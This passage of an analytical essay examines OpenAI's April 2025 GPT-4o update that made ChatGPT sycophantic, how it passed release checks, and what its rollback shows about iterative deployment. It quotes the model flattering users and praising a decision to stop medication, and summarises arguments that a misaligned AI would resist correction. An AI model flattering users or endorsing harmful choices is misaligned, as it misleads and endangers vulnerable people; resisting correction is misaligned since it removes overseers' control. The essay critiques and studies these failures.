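# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy update and rollback as evidence on iterative deployment

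## Sycophancy, model updates and what happened in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, to give it a more intuitive personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised them and agreed with them whatever they wrote, and within days OpenAI withdrew the update and restored an earlier version. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A longer account published on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains how the company trains its models and checks them before release.

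### What the updated model wrote

Most of the public evidence consists of screenshots, some of them comic, that users posted on X and Reddit. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) attributes that answer to HH, OpenAI's internal name for the version it withdrew. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Another user submitted a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a gag gift. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced the reply, including the line "It's not just smart — it's genius." According to the title of the original Reddit post, ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into the venture.

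In other cases, ChatGPT flattered the user personally. Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, asked about his own IQ in a misspelled, ungrammatical message. ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145, higher than roughly 98 to 99.7 per cent of people, according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery* (2025).

The dangerous examples mostly concern illness. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT they had decided to stop taking medication and received the reply "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on the case. On 28 April, an AI commentary account on X posted a more widely circulated example, a prompt whose narrator has stopped taking medication and left the family, convinced that relatives were behind radio signals coming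 through the walls. ChatGPT's answer, which VentureBeat printed in full, included "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." VentureBeat presented the prompt as an example, meaning a test of the model, but some retellings omitted that detail. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025), for instance, describes a user reporting their own symptoms.

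ChatGPT had flattered people before the update, so it takes some checking to establish that a given answer came from HH, the withdrawn version. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025), an internet culture encyclopedia entry, mentions earlier complaints ("glazing" is slang for excessive praise), and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April and first adjusted the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, so a conversation from that weekend would have involved HH in its original form. Several of the entry's screenshots date from those two days. In one, a user objects to the flattery, and ChatGPT compliments the user in reply on "a higher level of self-awareness than most".

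The examples above are harder to date. The cereal cafe example rests on the Times's attribution, and the BBC's medication case rests on the user's own account, which Gerken connects with the update without dating the conversation. The radio-signals answer appeared on the Monday, after the first adjustment and around the time the rollback began, so it probably came from HH with amended instructions. Del Valle reported in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that an editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured answer. This doesn't discredit the screenshot, because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary, and two people could have been using different versions during the switch. But screenshots can only show what the model could produce, not how often ordinary users got such answers.

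### The forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Praising a good essay or agreeing with a true statement is not sycophancy. AI researchers used the term well before 2025. In 2021 the research analyst Ajeya Cotra contrasted "sycophants", models that tell users what they want to hear, with "saints", which behave as they should, and "schemers", which only pretend to help. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises her distinction and later experiments.

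The simplest form of sycophancy to test is agreement with a false claim. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites research in which models accepted incorrect mathematical statements after prompting from the user. It also cites a 2023 study in which the AI company Anthropic used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains, to test preference models. These programs predict which of two answers a person would choose, and they often scored a well-written answer that affirmed the misconception above an accurate one.

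A model can also start with the right answer and abandon it when the user objects, even if the user offers no new argument. The same Anthropic study found that assistants were easily swayed, repeated users' mistakes, and adjusted their answers to match users' beliefs.

Unearned praise is harder to identify, since there is often no factual claim to check. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, recounted that the writer Tim Urban pasted recent chapters of his manuscript into the updated GPT-4o and reported that he now felt "like Mark Twain". The chapters may well have been good, so someone would have to judge their quality before calling the praise sycophantic.

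The most serious form of sycophancy is endorsing harmful plans or beliefs, as in the medication cases. Some examples are absurd. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes an exchange in which ChatGPT appeared to reassure a user who claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. In its first statement, OpenAI mainly described flattery and agreeableness. In its second, it broadened the description to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

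OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy on both factual and subjective matters. The substance of a factual answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. On a subjective matter, such as a request for criticism, the model should act as "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". Testers with an answer key can count how often a model accepts a false claim or drops a correct answer, but to assess praise and endorsement they have to judge what is in the user's interest. Nearly all the well-known answers from April 2025 were praise or endorsement, so a model could do well on a test of factual agreement and still produce them.

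Sycophancy also occurs in other companies' models and varies with the subject of conversation. Anthropic examined how people seek personal guidance from its model, Claude, and found sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent about relationships. Willison, who quoted the figures in May 2026, noted that Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions.

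### How a model changes while keeping its name

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Post-training then shapes how it answers, in what OpenAI describes as two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, and each response receives a score, called the reward signal. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely.

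OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The choice and weighting of these signals determine much of a model's personality, so a company can change that personality considerably without changing the base model. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations). OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them in one model. Each of these had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

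Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation, is a quicker way to change a model's behaviour than training. Users got ChatGPT to reveal its prompt before and after OpenAI's first fix, and Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two versions. In the earlier one, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to "adapt to the user’s tone and preference" and to try to match the user's "vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", though OpenAI did not confirm that the sentence about tone and vibe caused them.

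A new system prompt can soften a model's behaviour quickly, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's on the Sunday night before it began the full rollback, which took around 24 hours. But Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and prompting alone will not easily remove it (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). Researchers who spoke to Fortune (2025) also doubted quick remedies and regarded sycophancy as a problem for the whole industry.

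A company can change a model's post-training or system prompt without changing the product's name. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, and over the following year it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under that name. The announcement of the 27 March 2025 update, preserved in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) on OpenAI's community forum, described a model that "feels more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". Developers who built on OpenAI's technology could use the label "chatgpt-4o-latest", which always pointed to the newest version. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the last week of April were using a different model from the week before, under the same name.

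OpenAI told users little about these differences. It later said that it had expected the April update to be subtle, had not announced it proactively and had not described the changes in enough detail. It had earlier said that it lacked good methods for tracking small shifts in behaviour, and it called model updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, complained in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that every couple of months users got a supposedly smarter model with a better personality, under the same name and with no explanation of what that meant. The shared name also makes events harder to reconstruct, and published accounts disagree about which version of GPT-4o the rollback restored.

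OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but still changes models without renaming them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a "Personality System Prompt Update" to a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, in January 2026. OpenAI updated that model again the next month to make its tone more measured. Around October 2026, OpenAI was telling developers that the version behind one of its model names "will be regularly updated".

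### Iterative deployment and the two readings

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps, learning from real use and correcting problems before the next step. The premise is that some faults appear only when many people use a system, so developers do better to find them through small changes they can still reverse.

OpenAI expressed a version of this idea in its second statement, writing that its tests would not catch everything and that, for subtle matters such as tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems". Two common readings of the April episode share the same basic facts.

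On the first reading, iterative deployment worked. A fault that OpenAI's tests had missed became obvious within a weekend of general use, and the company could undo the change because it still had an earlier version. It then published an account of its mistakes and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking, meaning that they could stop a release by themselves. OpenAI learned this from an update to an existing chatbot, before it had to manage more capable systems.

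On the second reading, the episode shows a failure of pre-release checks. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its own Model Spec prohibited sycophancy, and it released the update after some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Hundreds of millions of people then had access to a model whose main fault nobody had measured, and a rollback could not take back the advice some of them had already received. Georgetown Law judges the release premature. PC Gamer says the industry norm is to release chatbots to the public and worry about the results afterwards.

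## The case for iterative deployment and its critics

In early March 2025, about seven weeks before the April update, OpenAI defended iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The first critics responded within days. Both sides were arguing about how a company should approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), not about sycophancy. AGI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work at least as well as people.

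### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment depends on its view that the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the next, developers can make the next one safe by studying how people use the current one. OpenAI therefore concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment, when systems that solved toy problems would suddenly become able to change the world. On that earlier view, developers could prepare only by treating today's weak systems as though they were dangerous.

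OpenAI expected releases to help it learn about misuse, give society time to adapt and let people benefit from AI in the meantime. An earlier OpenAI essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, added that planning without feedback was difficult because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. It argued that releasing weaker versions first would leave fewer situations in which developers had only one chance to get something right. The blogger Scott Alexander restated the idea in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, writing that people prepare better when change is gradual and they have actual systems to think about.

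OpenAI qualified its case for iterative deployment. It still promised to test models before release, and it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It said it might restrict a model to trusted users or a constrained environment if the risks grew too large. In the earlier essay, it had also said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not say how it would tell when that had happened.

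### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI cited GPT-2, a language model that it announced in February 2019 and at first withheld, as an example of its old way of thinking. Miles Brundage, who worked on that release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

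OpenAI's own documents from 2019 largely support him. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was withholding the full model because people might use it for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It didn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. It released a much smaller version, calling the decision an experiment and admitting it was not sure it was right. In May it released a larger version publicly and shared two still larger ones with partners in AI and security.

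The partners' findings then informed the last step, the release of the largest model that November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that people rated this model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest model's, and that the small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release it. Other partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI was already learning from one step before taking the next, although six years later it described GPT-2 as the product of a different philosophy.

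It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive. By November 2019 OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which suggests that it had worried too much. But the public had only had the smaller models until then, so this could not show what would have happened after a full release in February. Brundage conceded that a full release would probably have been fine in hindsight, but denied that this made it a responsible choice given what people knew at the time. Mowshowitz took a similar view in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, writing that the point of releasing in steps is to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off.

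OpenAI seems to have softened the passage after publishing it. In the version that Mowshowitz copied, OpenAI described a level of caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power and wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. Brundage also quoted the word "disproportionate". The later version has "outsized" and "initially didn't release" instead, but keeps the contrast between the old approach and the new one.

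Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought the passage made concerns look alarmist and implied that a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to act on them, and "otherwise, just keep shipping" (post quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan, 2025). The best reply is in other parts of OpenAI's statement, where the company wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it looks for dangerous behaviour in secure settings even when nobody has observed it in the world.

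Jack Clark, who also worked on GPT-2, replied differently in *GPT2, Five Years On*. He warned that people are bad at judging the timing and severity of imagined risks, which makes such risks a poor basis for action now (quoted in Willison, 2024). But Clark was mainly warning against giving governments powers they would never hand back. A company can quickly reverse a decision to delay its own product, so his warning has less force against Brundage.

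OpenAI's statement doesn't specify how much evidence must support a concern before the company stops a release, which leaves one part of the complaint unanswered. The company faced a minor version of that question in April, when some of its expert testers had doubts but no measurement to support them.

### Errors that cannot be undone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. It published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* in a series whose contributors speak for themselves, not the institute. The response challenges OpenAI's use of "continuous". Forecasters call AI progress continuous when a new result fits the trend they would have extrapolated from past data. Such progress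 is predictable but can still be too fast for people to prevent a disaster they predicted. OpenAI itself expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and to change it more than the centuries since the 1500s have.

OpenAI had conceded part of this in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly and judged a slower transition easier to make safe. Speed matters because learning from experience takes time. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) compares AI with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights but took 50 years to cut its fatality rate roughly a hundredfold. AI developers are unlikely to have 50 years, and they lack a single outcome to track, comparable to whether a plane landed safely. This lack already makes sycophancy hard to measure, because no one outcome shows whether a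 conversation went well.

The institute's own statement, *The Problem*, goes further and argues that trial and error fails altogether when one error can end the process. On this argument, many of the problems of controlling a superintelligence do not appear in systems weak enough to experiment on safely, so developers would first meet them in a system capable of killing everyone. If that system had the wrong goal, it would also have a reason to resist correction, because a new goal would interfere with the one it was pursuing. A company could therefore lose the ability to reverse its mistake.

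In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with the Viking 1 Mars lander, which engineers had designed to receive software updates from Earth. In November 1982 they sent one to manage its failing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and the engineers never regained contact. Yudkowsky also answers the appeal to continuity with the fall of France in 1940. The German army came through the Ardennes continuously, one battalion after another, and France still had no time to rebuild its defences.

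The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the best reply in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). Developers can still learn from failures that aren't catastrophic, for example by catching an AI trying to seize control. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Before the moon landing, engineers learned what they needed by working in similar but less dangerous settings.

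MIRI's defenders accept that developers can learn this way. In the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's post, one of them argued that the question had always been whether developers learn enough from weaker systems before the first irrecoverable failure. Another participant agreed that the dispute is quantitative and concerns how far lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, but doubted that Yudkowsky's historical analogies could settle it.

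The April episode can't settle it either, because the withdrawn model had no means of stopping OpenAI from replacing it. Its rollback is therefore evidence about recoverable failures only. OpenAI accepts in principle that learning by release has a limit. In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that empirical research could help the world decide whether to slow down. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment of present systems on the related condition that developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

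### Four choices behind one phrase

Both sides use "iterative deployment" to cover four separate choices: how often a company releases updates, how much each update changes, how gradually it reaches users, and whether the company can roll it back.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that frequent releases help most when each one changes little. He doubted that this described OpenAI, since some of its new systems could differ greatly from those before them. GPT-4o's updates were closer to his ideal, with five major ones in about a year. But a company can misjudge how large a change is. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, and the engineering may well have been modest. Users are affected by the change in the model's behaviour, and a company knows how large that change is only if it measures the right behaviour.

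A company can release a system gradually by publishing different sizes of a model over time or by giving one model to a few people first. OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, which Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses as its example of staged release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists staged release to limited groups of users among the decisions that can substantially affect exposure to risk. Nolan noted that OpenAI's March 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told her that gradual rollouts could still expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers had fully dealt with it.

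A company can learn a lot from releasing an update to a small group of users. One per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users is five million people. A fault that seriously affected one user in 100,000 would affect about 50 of them, compared with 5,000 people if everyone had the update. Those 50 cases would be enough to find the fault, provided that somebody was looking for it.

Whether a release can be reversed depends largely on who holds the model. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. In a comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI explained that it had been able to cut off hackers using its models only because they depended on its service. A company can also lose control of a model by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted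 service, and according to Solaiman the weights leaked 12 days later.

By these distinctions, the two releases had little in common. OpenAI released GPT-2 slowly, but could not withdraw any version once it had published the weights. The April update reached ChatGPT's users within days, and OpenAI could withdraw it in about a day. When OpenAI restated its doctrine in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it specified limited, monitored deployment with the ability to pause or roll back.

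### Whether a personality update counts

The April update may not have been iterative deployment in OpenAI's sense, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems, each partly so that people can prepare for the next. The update mainly adjusted an existing model's personality, and OpenAI released it too quietly to give society much chance to adapt. Software companies routinely release updates like this without a theory of AI safety. Mowshowitz suspects that even for major models, OpenAI's reasons for iterative deployment are primarily commercial, and he considers it essentially a coincidence that safety considerations currently favor the same approach.

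However, the update relied on the same mechanism. OpenAI released a model, expected that use would reveal what its tests had missed, and kept an earlier version in reserve. The update is therefore a fair test of the mechanism, but it is weak evidence for or against the larger claim that developers learn how to make AGI safe by deploying today's systems.

The update was also an easy test of iterative deployment, because the model was familiar and the company expected the change to be small and could reverse it. Success would therefore be weak evidence about harder cases. A serious failure would be worrying, since a company that cannot manage a routine update has no reason to expect to do better with an unfamiliar and more capable system.

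"Learning from use" can mean that employees study what went wrong and decide what to change, or that a company trains the model directly on signals from its users. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that when users' choices determine what later models learn from, those choices act as a hidden reward that developers find hard to understand or control, and that can work against safety training. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests on employees learning from failures. But the April update also trained the model on users' ratings, so use may have contributed to the fault as well as revealed it.

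### The alternative of rare releases

Critics of the April update need to say what OpenAI should have done instead. If OpenAI had updated GPT-4o only once a year, it could have tested each version for much longer. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. But extra months of the same tests would not have revealed the fault, because none of them measured sycophancy. The time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it differently, for instance by asking the uneasy testers what bothered them and building a test from their answers.

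A yearly release would also have combined many more changes, and even the few in the April update seem to have interacted badly. Four changes can interact in six pairs, and 20 changes in 190, so engineers would have had far more possible causes to check. Rolling back the release would have taken a year of improvements away from users, perhaps including safety fixes, so the company would have had a stronger reason to patch the faulty version instead of withdrawing it.

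However, developers can release updates often and still roll each one out gradually. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends staged rollouts with criteria for accepting or reversing an update automatically. In a "shadow" rollout, the new version processes real requests but users don't see its answers. In a "canary" rollout, a small share of users receive it first. Staging slows improvement, so the survey suggests strict checks for tools that can do a lot of damage and looser ones for assistants that can only read information. A change to a chatbot's personality could easily have qualified for the looser checks, even though a conversation alone can persuade someone to stop taking medication.

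Companies can now also learn from how people use the current model before releasing a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the candidate model writes the next answer in real conversations between users and the current model. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimates how common they would be. If the company releases the model, it repeats the measurements on real traffic to check its predictions.

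The method would suit a fault like the one in the April update, which appeared in ordinary conversations. But because the earlier part of each conversation stays fixed, it tests only the new model's next answer, not how the model and a user might reinforce each other over many exchanges. It also needs recent conversations with a similar model, which a company that updates often is more likely to have.

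### What the argument needs

For iterative deployment to justify releasing an update like April's, five conditions have to hold.

1. The fault shows itself in use. Some faults are hard for users to notice, and sycophancy can be one of them, since the people it misleads may be pleased with the answers. MIRI's argument is that the most dangerous faults will not show themselves until it is too late.

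2. Someone reads the signal quickly. Ratings and usage figures can rise while a model gets worse, and complaints help only if they reach a person who can act on them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described the general problem in terms of control theory: a system is lost when it goes off course faster than its controller can correct it.

3. Reversal restores a sound state. The company needs a working way to go back and an earlier version worth going back to. The Viking engineers lost their means of sending a correction. A chatbot company is more likely to discover that the fault had been building up over several updates, in which case the earlier version has a milder form of it.

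4. The harm before reversal is small. This depends on how many people use the faulty version, for how long, what share of them it affects and how badly. Silly praise for a business idea may do no damage even on a very large scale, whereas one person who abandons a necessary treatment can suffer permanent harm.

5. The lesson changes later releases. At a minimum, the company should test for the same fault before it releases another model. OpenAI's larger argument about AGI requires more than that, because its developers would have to learn something that helps them with faults they have not yet seen.

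## How the update passed OpenAI's checks

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on the April update before releasing it, and in one of them its experts noticed that something was wrong. Most of what outsiders know about these checks comes from OpenAI's second statement, a post-mortem published a week after the launch, and from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, published that November.

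### What the two accounts can establish

The post-mortem is first-hand evidence about procedure, because OpenAI knows which tests it ran and which results could stop a launch. Its admissions are credible because a company has little to gain from falsely saying it overrode its own experts. Nathan Lambert predicted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that people would cite the post-mortem as one of the best summaries of how AI developers make these decisions. Willison compared it to a good report on a service outage.

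OpenAI did not disclose how many users tried the model before launch or for how long, what the model scored on any evaluation, how many experts had doubts, or who made the final decision. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI argues that developers should report both how they get models to follow their published rules and how well the models follow them. OpenAI's post-mortem describes the process at some length but gives no figures on how well GPT-4o followed the Model Spec.

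The Times fills some of these gaps. Some of its sources spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. But individual details come from far fewer than 40 people. Four employees described how users responded to HH, three described an internal discussion of sycophancy, and one member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found the model "off". All of them spoke knowing that the launch had gone badly, and anyone who had opposed it would have good reason to remember their objections.

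The accounts agree on the main facts: users liked the model in a small trial, some experts were uneasy, and OpenAI followed the users' preference. The company and its anonymous employees had different reasons to slant the story, so their agreement is considerable evidence, even though many employees had presumably read the post-mortem before they talked to reporters.

### The release process

OpenAI tested the April update's changes individually before merging them, then tested the combination. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy, so a fault that arose only when the changes interacted could go undetected.

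The Times reports that engineers made many variants of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes, hoping to improve its science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. They kept a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety evaluations and tried those on users, who liked the variant called HH best. The user trial therefore served both to choose a variant and to check it. If the variants differed in how much they flattered people, and people liked being flattered, the trial would have tended to favor a more flattering one. In that case, HH's popularity was partly a result of the selection, which made it poor evidence that the model was sound.

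OpenAI's offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of prompts, without real users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. The April results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI could drop a variant that scored poorly, but it did not list these evaluations among those that could block a launch.

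Fixed prompts are also a poor test of memory, one of the features the update changed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that to test memory properly, OpenAI would have to invent users with realistic histories, and it could never invent enough to cover normal use.

OpenAI's employees call their hands-on testing a "vibe check". Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend time with each new version to catch what the automated tests and user trials miss. They judge whether its answers seem helpful, respectful and in line with the company's values. This time, some of them said that the new version, HH, felt slightly off. The Times reports that it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. The testers' opinion could not block the launch.

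The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions on subjects such as suicide and health, and checked whether its most advanced models could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, for those models and for risky new products. Tests for deception and for hallucination, the invention of false information, mainly tracked the company's overall progress. OpenAI published no safety results for the April update, which presumably passed.

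When a person tells ChatGPT that they have stopped taking their medication, the danger is that the model will approve, even though the person is not malicious and may not be asking for information. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica Hullman (2025) called it naive to separate a model's personality from its safety, given the evidence that chatbots can persuade people of falsehoods. She conceded that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than those of giving out specific dangerous information.

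In the last check, an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version, HH, to a small number of users and compared their responses with other users'. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI didn't describe the A/B test as able to block a launch, and in April the results became the main argument for launching.

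These figures are averages, and an average can rise while a few people come to harm. Suppose 10,000 people try a new version and 4,000 of them return each day, when 3,900 would have returned to the old one. The new version also encourages ten others to do something dangerous. The return rate rises from 39 to 40 per cent and doesn't show what happened to those ten, who may have given their answers a thumbs-up.

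OpenAI also had some reason to be careful about treating frequent use as a good sign. In late 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began a study that included a month-long trial with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, so the result doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems. But it does mean that a rise in daily use isn't enough evidence that a model is good for people.

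OpenAI lists the vibe check before the A/B test, while the Times places it afterwards, as the last test before general release. Designers may well have used the model at both stages. When they raised their doubts matters because OpenAI could have designed the A/B test to investigate doubts raised beforehand, whereas any raised afterwards were about a version that had already done better in the test.

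### The decision to launch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though it had done well in evaluations and with users. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. On 25 April, Altman announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". A week later, OpenAI called the decision wrong and wrote that its experts had been noticing something its other tests missed.

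Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage should matter. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success. Neither account reports who approved the launch or how much weight that person gave this figure.

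Lambert attributes the decision to researchers' tendency to trust numbers over hunches, since they make progress by raising scores on good benchmarks. People testing a slightly odd model can also come to doubt their own impressions. He quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because a company is measuring the wrong thing. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe check.

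Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had intended the change and reversed it only because users complained. He disagrees, and writes that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies don't have increasing user retention "remotely on their radar". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) summarises a Reddit question-and-answer session in which Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's Model Behavior team, also denied that the change was intentional. She blamed subtle shifts in training and too much weight on short-term feedback.

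The Times's account of Turley's measurements makes retention look more important than Lambert suggests, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted ChatGPT to flatter people. A company that counts returning users as a success can choose a flattering model without meaning to, by choosing the version that scores best.

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, would give the expert testers a veto. If they collectively think that something is off, the company would have to convince them before it could launch. At a minimum, he argues, it should not release the model until it finds out what is bothering them. Hullman has less confidence in such judgements. She accepts that experts may detect subtle shifts better than benchmarks do, but expects their sense of what is appropriate to vary between people and over time. She also doubts that this sense reliably indicates how risky an update is.

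The testers' record would help to settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published it, and neither account mentions how often the testers had objected to earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If they objected to most of those updates, their unease in April carried little information, and a veto would have stopped many good releases. Lambert does say that models that feel odd are common. Mowshowitz's minimum demand, that OpenAI ask the testers to explain themselves, needs less evidence because it might have taken only a few days. Neither account explains why this update could not wait that long.

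### The disputed warning

OpenAI and some of its employees give different impressions of how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. It also wrote that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

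Both statements could be literally true. A team can discuss a problem in a chat channel without recording it as a test finding, and a tester who disliked the gushing language might well have called it a problem of tone. The channel could also have been part of the longer-running discussions that OpenAI mentions. The Times mentions the channel after the vibe check and before the decision to launch, but does not date it.

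If the channel existed before the launch and concerned HH, some of the people best qualified to judge had connected the odd tone with sycophancy, though anyone reading the post-mortem alone would probably conclude that no tester had. Three people's recollection is decent evidence that the channel existed, but weaker evidence of what people wrote there. Neither account establishes whether the person who approved the launch had read it.

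The channel's creation date and messages would resolve most of this, and investigators may eventually obtain them. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on several subjects, including sycophancy and user retention.

If OpenAI's version is right, its experts had a vague feeling that something was wrong but no test that could confirm it. But if staff had identified the fault by name, as the employees say, then the company released the model anyway, which is a failure of judgement more than of measurement. In both versions, a few people noticed the problem by talking to the model before its general release, which weakens the argument that only real-world use could have revealed it. The response of millions of users did show, however, that the testers' doubts deserved more weight than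 OpenAI had given them.

### Whether a suitable test existed

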